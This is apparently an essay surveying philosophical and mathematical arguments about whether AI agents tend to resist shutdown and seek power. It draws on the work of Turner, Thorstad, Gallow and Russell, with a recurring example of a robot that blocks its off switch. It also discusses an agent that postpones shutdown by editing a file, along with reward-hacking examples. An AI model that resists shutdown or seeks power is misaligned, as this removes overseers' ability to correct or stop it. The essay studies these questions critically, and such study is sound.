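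### Whether most goals really favour survival

The claim that survival helps with "most" goals is hard to test because nobody has a list of all possible goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to examine an agent whose basic desires are selected at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found biases towards particular choices but no guarantees. The biases include some that Bostrom would recognise, towards keeping one's desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on".

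Some goals are clear exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Such exceptions matter less for Bostrom's argument than for Omohundro's. Omohundro wrote of advanced systems "of any design", though he also discussed exceptions to some of the drives.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic question about what it means for survival to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, one thing promotes another by making it more likely. The coffee sum can use this account because the robot has two clear alternatives, leaving the switch alone or disabling it. A claim about most goals in most situations has no such fixed comparison. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor one based on how well an action fits a goal supports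 the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

*The Veto Variable* offers a way to defend the claim about self-preservation without counting goals. If a goal needs a period of continued operation, a shutdown before the end of that period lowers the chance of achieving it. For example, a robot can't finish a two-hour job if it is shut down after one hour. This argument seems right for tasks in progress, which are the main concern here. But it doesn't support the claim about resources or show how large the loss is.

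The loss from a shutdown may even be zero. Suppose a second robot is ready to take over whenever the first one stops. Switching off the first robot is then a small loss if the goal is that somebody gets a coffee, but as large a loss as before if the goal is that *this* robot delivers it. A user who asks for coffee almost certainly means the first goal, but a trained robot may have learned the second.

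### Whether a machine has to keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both hold that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because a later version with another goal won't pursue the present one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that this follows from instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent never breaks this rule by giving up a goal, because before the change it has not yet failed at anything, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

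One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. By then, the goal she is acting against is no longer hers.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts the paper's example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is knowingly choosing something that will prevent it. Southan and his co-authors anticipated an objection like this. They answer that agents normally shouldn't throw away the means they will need later, but that this rule doesn't apply when the means is the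 goal itself, because any failure comes only once the goal has gone. The critic objects that irrationality consists in not taking the steps a goal requires, rather than in failing to achieve it, and Marian skips a necessary step while she still has the goal.

Other readers traced the dispute to how an agent scores the future. Let *sₜ* be the state of the world at time *t*, and *Vₜ* the standard the agent uses to judge it at that time. An agent could add up *V₀*(*sₜ*) over all future times, judging every later state by the goal it has now. This agent has a reason to protect its goal, because if the goal changed, its later self would stop producing what it now values. Or it could add up *Vₜ*(*sₜ*), judging each state by whatever goal it will have by then. One reader points out that such an agent would want to change its goal at once to something very easy to achieve. Southan doesn't accept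 that his argument depends on either formula. He sees it as showing that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, not as predicting what an agent will do.

He also grants that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. This makes the objection much weaker against Bostrom, who claimed only that many agents are *likely* to pursue such instrumental goals. A planner that judges its options by its present goal will tend to protect that goal even if rationality doesn't require it to. The timing problem is more damaging to the claim that a rational agent *must* keep its goal.

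The argument also seems to prove too much. A robot that is off arguably has no goal either, so by similar reasoning the coffee robot would not fail at anything when someone switches it off. Most people would say that, before the shutdown, it had a reason to avoid it. If they are right, it is hard to see why Marian has no reason to press her button.

One reader argued that AI systems may well keep their goals anyway, because humans do and current systems seem to a bit too. Southan found this plausible but noted that it relies on knowing something about the systems, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover machines quite unlike any that exist. The coffee robot example hardly depends on whether AI systems keep their goals, since the robot can resist a shutdown without any interest in keeping its goal after the coffee has arrived.

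### Seeing the gain and having the means

Premises 3 and 4 are easier to grant for some machines than for others. A robot vacuum may navigate well but have no representation of its own off switch, so it can't plan around the switch. Omohundro thought the reasoning was easy, and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew understood a one-sentence version of the argument and explained it to his friends. A language model has an advantage because its training set is full of text about off switches. But the coffee robot needs to know more than that machines can't work while they are off. It also has to notice that this hand is moving towards this switch, and to predict what would happen if it got in the way. A robot that can do that may also predict that getting in the way would make its owner angry enough to send it back to the shop.

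Engineers can put the switch out of the robot's reach or deny a program access to its own code. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would hold. He said in his talk that if changing itself would serve a system's goals, the system will treat a barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another program to make the changes it can't make itself. He was speaking of systems "truly intelligent and powerful" enough to do this, but an ordinary robot can't disable a switch it can't reach.

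The means can be simple, though. A robot that can talk can ask its owner not to switch it off until the coffee is poured. A software agent may be able to postpone a shutdown by editing a file, if its account has permission, and this doesn't take great intelligence. Premise 4 therefore depends at least as much on the access people give a system as on its intelligence.

### What else the system cares about

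Premise 5 is the part of the argument most open to objection. Thorstad's point about the bank robbery applies to shutdown too, since a machine's goals may also include doing what people want. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about which goals a machine has and how much weight each has. In the coffee case, the robot will leave the switch alone if it gives "do what my owner wants" a weight of more than 0.0855 against disabling it, even if no engineer adds a special penalty.

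Russell replies that people are bad at putting everything they care about into an objective. In *Human Compatible* he imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run trials. Thorstad gave much the same task to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. The answer was no, with the explanation that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

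This is good evidence that a language model doesn't need every human value spelled out. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would act, because the model was answering a hypothetical question and had nothing to gain from the bad option. A person who says in an interview that they would never cut corners may mean it and still cut them in the last week of a late project.

Simple trained systems have got goals wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that its trainers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was rewarded for how high the top of a red Lego brick was when released. This was supposed to teach it to stack the brick on a blue one, but it stood the red brick on end. In both cases the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Goals can also go wrong when the rewards were right but the setting changes. An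 agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad answers that many of these examples rely on very simple systems, and that broader training should make such errors rarer, as it does in people. He adds that a small error isn't enough for a catastrophe. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea technically has the wrong goal but isn't dangerous. A catastrophe would require a machine to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or to value something else so highly that it outweighed everything else.

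I find this persuasive as a reply to arguments for catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about the coffee robot's modest behaviour. A robot could give human welfare nearly the right weight and still hold up an arm for the few seconds it takes to finish pouring, because doing so harms nobody very much.

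## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Over the past decade a few researchers have used small artificial worlds to check whether survival helps with most goals. Each world has a finite list of possible outcomes, and a goal is a way of scoring them, so the researchers can count how many goals are better served by staying on. They usually find that most are. Most of the dispute is over whether such a count can be used to predict what a machine with a particular goal, trained by particular people, will do.

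### One outcome against three

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. A state is a complete description of a situation. An action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes randomly, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

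Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

For the coffee robot, "in the corridor with an empty cup" might be a state and "turn left" an action. "Off" is also a state, but no action leads out of it.

In a simpler version of the robot's world, the robot either accepts shutdown or stays on. Accepting shutdown leads to one final state, "off", while staying on leads to a choice of three others. The robot is patient enough that only the final state matters. Each possible goal is a set of values for the four final states, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying on is best unless "off" has the highest value. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on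 is best for 3/4 of goals. If staying on leads to a choice of *n* final states, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

If we now fix the value of "off" at 0.95 and draw the other three as before, staying on is best only if at least one of the three beats 0.95. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The robot's options are the same as before, and only the range of likely goals has changed.

| Final states to choose from after staying on | Staying on is best, all values random | Staying on is best, "off" fixed at 0.95 |
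|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 37% |
| 14 | 93% | 51% |

With enough options, staying on will probably be worth more than even a highly valued "off", since at least one of fourteen draws will probably exceed 0.95. But this relies on the draws being independent. Fourteen slightly different ways of standing in the kitchen, all worth about the same to the robot, would behave more like one draw. And if the designers give "off" the highest possible value, extra options make no difference.

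### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed this kind of counting into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They asked whether the worry about power-seeking machines came from attributing human traits to them, as LeCun and others had suggested, or from the structure of the choices the machines face.

They define the power of a state *s* as

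POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The average is over a chosen range of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

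In the example of the fork, an agent that has stayed on can move to the best of three final states and remain there. If that state is worth *m*, the agent collects *m* at every later step, which adds up to *m* × γ/(1 − γ) after discounting, and the factor in front turns this back into *m*. The power of having stayed on is therefore the average of the best of three random draws, which is 3/4. The power of "off" is the average of a single draw, 1/2. The share of goals that favour staying on is also 3/4, because the chance that a uniform draw for "off" falls below *m* is *m*, and the average of *m* is 3/4.

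In the paper's example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can stay in either of two states in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one and visit the other at most every second step. For a very patient agent, the formula gives about 0.50 for shutdown, 0.58 for the left room and 0.67 for the right room.

Power in this sense implies less than power over people. It also depends on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal included is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek this kind of power in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

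The definition of power also doesn't guarantee that the best move for most goals leads to the state with more power. In one small world that Turner and colleagues constructed, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is best for only a third of random goals. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have high power because it is much better for a few goals, even if the other move is better for most.

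The definition can also overstate what a real agent can do, because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version based on the best policy the agent knows. Under this version, an agent can gain power just by learning how to reach more states. One of their examples has five final states, two of them hidden among an astronomical number of useless actions. If the states' values are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that has found the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6.

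### The theorem about shutdown

Somebody could object to the choice to draw values uniformly. Turner and colleagues avoid that choice by using symmetry between goals. Four different numbers, say 0.95, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

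They call the set of all such reshufflings an *orbit*. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if no orbit has more members that count against it than for it, and they compare this to a vote.

The proof works by pairing goals. If a goal makes "off" the best state, swapping the value of "off" with that of another final state produces a goal that makes staying on best. Each goal that favours "off" has its own partner, so a single swap guarantees that at least as many goals favour staying on as favour "off". The fork has three possible swaps, which is why the margin there is three to one. The paper leaves open whether more swaps always mean a stronger tendency.

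Their result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future and can reach at least two states in which it could remain forever. Shutdown is one such state. For any one of these states, the agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as there under most reward functions. If there is a third such state, some orbits (sets of reward functions that differ only in which states get which rewards) have a strict majority for ending up elsewhere. An agent can't leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must have avoided it altogether.

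The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a truly optimal policy. It also assumes that rewards depend on the states the agent visits, not the route it took, and that the agent is infinitely patient. Patience matters because an agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer a room with more exits. Turner and colleagues have a separate result for less patient agents, but it requires the futures open after one of two moves to contain an exact relabelled copy of those open after the other, a condition they concede is hard to satisfy.

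One illustration is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes any other way, he can still reach thousands of patterns of play that could continue indefinitely. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

However, the theorem applies to any single state in which an agent could stay. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the middle of a room. For most reward functions, it won't stay at that spot for good, although it may pass through. Standing by the table after delivering coffee is also a single state, so for most goals a patient robot won't end up there either. People who assign a task deliberately pick a goal that a random draw would be unlikely to produce, so they may not learn much about that goal from a theorem about most goals.

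Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice. They state only as a conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Taking resources from somewhere else

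Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes their model in detail. The universe consists of separate regions. At each time step the agent invests resources in some regions and saves the rest, and an investment may yield new resources. The agent scores each region and tries to maximize the total. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that always returns at least what the agent put in and sometimes returns more.

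The theorems show that an agent with no preferences about a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would raise its score elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This also holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as what happens there can't change its score by more than some amount *c* and the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

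In the coffee case, a spare battery raised the robot's expected score by 0.018. Suppose the only spare is inside somebody's torch. If keeping the torch working adds at most 0.01 to the robot's score, the robot will take the battery. If it could add as much as 0.05, the theorem doesn't determine whether the robot will take it.

The example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. If a 1 counts for 2 points in the region where humans live and 3 points in another region, each transfer from the human region to the other gains the agent one point, so it keeps making transfers for as long as it can.

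Thorstad's first objection is that the result for indifferent agents is unsurprising. As an example, he says he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. His second objection is that the designers set the weights. If they give the human region a weight of 4, the agent moves resources into it. He calls the assumption that they won't do this *designer neutrality*, because the theorem leaves out any judgement by the designers.

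The second complaint is fair, but a high weight isn't enough. In this model, an agent that cares a great deal about the human region fills it with 1s, which is good for the people there only if they want 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that the agent interferes with the region whatever the weight. They add that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's, but Thorstad points out that their theorems don't establish this. The theorems prove only that caring somewhat about a thing doesn't protect it once the gain from using it up is large enough.

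### Agents that aren't optimal

Real machines seldom find the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli addressed this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, which roughly means that if one setting of its parameters leads it to one outcome, another setting will lead it to an outcome in a larger set.

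One of their toy procedures takes a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and picks B otherwise. It doesn't maximize anything, but it is retargetable because changing the 1 to any other number switches the choice from A to B. It picks B for five of the six numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks A, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

This exception is useful to anyone designing an off switch. If A means "accept the shutdown", the stubborn procedure is a machine that accepts shutdown whatever its goal is. Under the theorem, it therefore matters less whether a machine maximizes reward than whether its response to the switch varies with its goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response varied with its instructions, so it was retargetable in a loose sense, at least in that test environment.

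Turner and Tadepalli speculated that the result would extend to advanced reinforcement learning. They suggested that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad correctly replies that this goes well beyond anything they proved and would need its own argument.

### Agents that have been through training

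Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar supplied part of such an argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent that has learned from one reward function and then meets a new situation in which it could shut down. They show that, under some assumptions, one can swap the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to, without changing any reward the agent received in training. So if a goal fits the rewards from training and favours shutdown, another goal fits them equally well and favours staying on.

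The argument holds only for a patient agent, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 once, and waiting in the corridor gives 1 at every step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which beats shutdown. If γ is 0.5, waiting is worth only 2, so shutdown is better.

The swap leaves the training rewards unchanged only if training didn't already fix the values of those two states. If the developers include shutdowns in training and reward the agent for complying, a goal with the values swapped would no longer fit those rewards. The argument would then apply only to shutdowns unlike any the agent had met, perhaps ones in the middle of a much longer job. The theorem also still only counts the goals that fit the training rewards. Training may strongly favour one of them,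 and the theorem gives no reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each.

Turner has had reservations about what the mathematics shows. Early on, he softened a claim about the link between power and instrumental convergence after noticing that it was partly tautological, because both sides of an equation depended on the same variable. His later argument that reward is not the optimization target, discussed earlier with the rubbish-tidying robot, is a bigger problem for the theorems. They treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but if he is right, the goals that systems learn need not match the reward functions people gave them.

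The theorems still apply to whatever goal a system ends up with, provided that it pursues the goal well. But we can no longer use them to work out how likely that goal is to favour staying switched on. Even if 18 out of 24 reward functions favour it, the share might be quite different among the systems that developers would get by training on those 24.

### Whether the number of options matters

Thorstad objects to the counting itself with an example he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem about keeping options open now favours entering it.

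The fork shows how easily this happens. Suppose shutdown leads to a choice of nine dreams, while staying on still leads to the same three final states. Nothing in the outside world has changed, but with random values, staying on is now best for only 3 goals in 12, down from 3 in 4.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, and that both have drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy fix for shutdown resistance. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that one dream is much like another and value them all alike. He sympathizes with the second reply, but it makes the argument depend on how the agent values the states on each side rather than on how many there are.

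The second reply is surely right for the coffee robot. None of the nine dreams has any value to it, because none contains coffee, and its reason to stay on never depended on counting states. The Dreamland Problem therefore damages the claim that shutdown is unattractive *because* it is a single state with no way out, but it does not affect the incentive to stay on in order to complete a task.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds an objection about reshuffling an agent's values. In the two-room world, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it shuts itself down. If the 3 were swapped with the value of a state in the right-hand room, the agent would go there instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, even though most reshufflings of them would make it behave differently.

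A defender could answer that the designers were lucky. Slightly different training might have given the agent the other values, and designers who train many agents will not always be lucky. Thorstad replies with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four options, only 6 make helping her the best. The other three quarters favour a crime, the same share that favoured staying on in the fork, yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal.

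Thorstad disputes the assumption that every reshuffling is about equally likely. The example shows that this assumption can fail badly, but not how badly it fails for machines. People know a good deal about how upbringing and ordinary decency keep philosophers from robbing old ladies, but comparable confidence about a trained system would have to come from its training and from tests of its behaviour. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent would prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. That is plausible when the alternative is so terrible, but it is less obvious that a robot would prefer shutting down to taking a few more seconds to finish pouring.

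He has two further objections that carry less weight here. The first, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the case for catastrophe needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity. This is a serious problem for deriving catastrophe from the theorem, but a minor one for the question of whether an ordinary machine would resist being switched off. The second, from the 2024 paper, is that models from reinforcement learning are too simple to describe an agent clever enough to take over the world. But a Markov decision process describes the choices open to an agent and what they lead to, and it doesn't limit how sophisticated the agent's reasoning about those choices can be. A scrupulous agent is one whose reward function gives a high value to "off" at the right moments, so the objection comes back to which reward functions are likely.

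### Random desires and a choice that isn't there

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assigns a degree of satisfaction to every complete way the world might turn out, so he doesn't need rewards at each step or a discount rate. He samples an agent's desires at random, in such a way that no outcome has a higher expected value than any other, values above the average are as likely as values below it, and knowing how much the agent likes one outcome gives no information about the rest.

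He proves that in a one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. This is compatible with the 3/4 in the fork, where staying on has an advantage only because the robot can then choose among three final states. If a die roll picked the state instead, staying on would be worth the average of three random values, which is as likely to be below the value of "off" as above it. The share of goals in favour of staying on would then fall from 75% to 50%.

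This agrees with one of the three biases Gallow finds, a bias towards acts that give the agent more choices later. The second is towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three acts, the most predictable act has about a 38% chance of being the best and the least predictable has about 29%. The third is towards keeping one's present desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this.

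He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. Under his assumptions, each act in a one-off decision among three has at least a 25% chance of being the best, so goals that favour a given act are never very rare when there are only a few options.

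Gallow also questions what counts as an outcome. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a robot in the kitchen with a full cup is in the same state whether it waited or knocked somebody over. Gallow prefers outcomes that include what the agent did to bring them about, since real agents can care about that. The difference can be large. Suppose the robot has to dodge a mechanic to stay on, and dislikes dodging enough to subtract 0.5 from the reward of each of the three final states it can reach that way. Staying on is then best for only about 27% of random goals. If dodging subtracts 0.2 instead, staying on is best for about 55%.

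Survival often brings later choices, so the bias towards more choices that Gallow describes will often favour staying on. But he insists that survival doesn't always bring more choices. In Thorstad's account of this argument, disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow, like everyone else in this debate, also has to say what "random" means. He grants for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are a random sample, but he finds it reasonable to think that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives. If so, neither his even odds nor Turner's three to one is a forecast.

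### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He thinks it gets something important right, but that earlier theorems make assumptions too narrow to show what. He objects in particular to assuming that rewards add up step by step or that the world has a special structure, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions. He instead uses a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes. The agent can value these outcomes in any way, but it must maximize expected utility. Tarsney admits that this is a substantive assumption, and he doubts the usual argument that any highly optimized agent must satisfy it.

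Within this framework he concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, in several precise senses of "power". But he also finds that options can be only partially ranked by power, because in many situations we cannot tell which option offers more of it without knowing something about the agent's goals.

A small case shows how this can happen. A robot can take a safe route, which ends in a choice between two outcomes, or a risky route, which ends in a choice among four others. On the risky route there is a 20% chance that the robot breaks down, which is a seventh outcome. Suppose first that each possible goal values one of the seven outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. The risky route is better for five of these seven goals, because only that route can lead to the outcome they value. Suppose instead that each goal values six outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The safe route then always scores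 1, and the risky route scores less only if the breakdown is the outcome valued at 0. Both sets of goals treat the seven outcomes equally, but the first set favors the risky route overall and the second favors the safe one.

Most everyday choices about whether to resist people are probably like this one. Dodging the mechanic keeps more options open but risks a fight, a damaged arm or a suspicious owner. Predicting what the robot will do requires knowing how much it wants the things it can get only by dodging.

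The ranking becomes clear when one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it likes. Whatever its goal, the agent then has no reason to prefer a different option, because it could still bring about anything that option leads to. If it chooses near-absolute power instead, it gives up very little. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power, unlike a coffee robot in a corridor.

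## Whether a machine needs feelings or something at stake

The theorems about power all start with an agent that scores outcomes and picks actions to reach the better ones. None of them includes fear, ambition or pain. People who make the missing-motive objection see this omission as the flaw, because they think such feelings are what make anyone fight for survival or power.

Critics disagree about what a machine lacks. Pinker, Zador and LeCun say it lacks evolved drives. The philosopher John Searle said it lacks real desires, which he thought only a conscious being could have. Others say that a machine has nothing to lose, so nothing can matter to it. An answer to one objection may not answer the others. For example, an engineer might build a survival drive into a machine with no consciousness, and a conscious machine might not mind being switched off.

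### Drives that come from evolution

Zador and LeCun's September 2019 article in Scientific American begins with the film computers HAL, which turns on a spaceship's crew to save itself, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war. They think such stories seem natural because people tend to confuse being clever with wanting to rule. People do this because intelligence helped individuals among our often violent primate ancestors to gain social dominance and have offspring. Zador and LeCun write that the drive to dominate came from natural selection, and that intelligence no more creates it than horns do.

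They think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and their worst case is a world war between armies of superintelligent robots still under human command.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker blames the fear on a muddled idea of intelligence. He says this idea owes more to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of all creatures from lowest to highest, and to "a Nietzschean will to power" than to modern science. In his view, people who think this way treat intelligence as a power that can achieve any goal, and assume that anything with enough of it will behave like a conqueror.

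This is a good reply to anyone who expects ambition to appear by itself once a machine is clever enough, but Bostrom and Russell expect a machine to protect itself because of the goal it already has. The evidence from animals has little bearing on that claim. Scientific American explains that male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. The elephants don't work out what fighting can win them, since natural selection has already fitted their behaviour to the reward. A machine that plans could work out for itself what an action would gain, without testosterone or an evolutionary history.

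### Desires that are real

Searle made his case in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the main passages. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious, and that this is enough for many purposes. But he argued that if people fear a superintelligence because of its malicious motives, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he told readers not to fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us".

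Hibbard replies that Searle has this backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. A self-driving car can run somebody over without malice, and Google worked hard to make its cars safe. He also lists other ways a computer could fail without ill will. It might distort its own observations, or it might alter the source of its approval, for example by changing the people who give that approval.

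Searle's argument counts against malice in machines, but the coffee case does not involve malice. Russell says in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a machine would resist being switched off because it is pursuing its objective and knows that it would fail if switched off, not because it "wants to stay alive". A follower of Searle may object to "knows" and "pursuing". We can instead say that the machine contains information about the switch and selects actions by their predicted effect on coffee deliveries, which leaves the coffee robot's calculations unchanged.

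Searle also wrote that unless the inner processes are right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". He was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain that does what real brains do, and there he has a point, because a machine that only imitates grief may teach us very little about how people grieve. But its behaviour is still relevant to the people around it.

### Something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland remarked that computers "don't give a damn". Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a biological argument for a similar view. A living cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. That chemistry depends on a membrane, itself made from those parts, that controls what goes in and out. The cell has to keep doing this work or it dies.

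Jaeger calls such a system *autopoietic*, or self-manufacturing. Its primary goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. People give an algorithm both its goal and the computer it runs on, and anyone can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting how well it works. He concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from a similar contrast but treat it as a design problem. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) argues that in an unpredictable world an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living organisms do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that feelings tell an animal when something needs repair. A machine with a sense of its own vulnerability should likewise act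 to reduce threats to its existence. It would have to monitor its own internal state to do so, and Man and Damasio think progress in soft robotics and deep learning has improved the prospects of building such a machine.

Russell quotes LeCun as saying that AIs won't have destructive emotions such as an instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Man and Damasio propose to build in something quite close to this instinct. If they succeed, machines will have something at stake, and the objection that nothing matters to them will be much weaker. But such a machine would protect itself because its designers made survival one of its goals, so it wouldn't be evidence that an *ordinary* task leads to self-preservation.

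Jaeger's contrast also leaves the coffee robot with an incentive to avoid being switched off. He grants that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of the physical world, and he mentions self-driving cars, but he objects that they always act on behalf of somebody else. The coffee robot's goal does come entirely from the person who sent it. The errand still fails if somebody switches the robot off, whether or not anything matters to the robot.

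His remark about storing and reloading does matter in practice, because if someone saves a program's work and restarts it an hour later, its task may lose only that hour. A goal-directed program may therefore have less reason to resist a shutdown than a person, who can't be restarted, has to resist death, at least when the program can expect a restart before the work is due. If the work is due in half an hour, the pause matters a good deal, even though it doesn't harm the program itself.

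### The 2019 exchange

Russell and LeCun argued about this question in the comments on LeCun's post announcing the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell stressed that the coffee robot in his toy model does best by disabling the human, no matter how small the chance that it will be switched off.

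Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. He said a robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could put a force field around its switch instead. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer. Russell replied that disabling the human is the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

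Russell's model refutes the claim that a machine needs emotions to protect itself, because one counterexample is enough. The robot in it needs only a goal, a model of its surroundings that includes the human and the switch, and an action that removes the danger. The model is much weaker evidence of how often such a plan would be worthwhile for real robots, since Russell chose which buttons the robot had and left out any penalty for pressing them. Zador's doubt about this is reasonable. But his own force field example also shows that emotions aren't necessary, because a robot that protects its switch with a force field is preserving itself without any instinct to do so.

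Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, acted mostly as moderator. He thought the dispute came down to whether people can close the gap between what they ask for and what they value. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not. He agreed with LeCun that designers have far more control over a machine's objective than anyone has over another person's objectives. He also worried that a machine smarter than its designers might stop them from setting its objective, and that one greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system.

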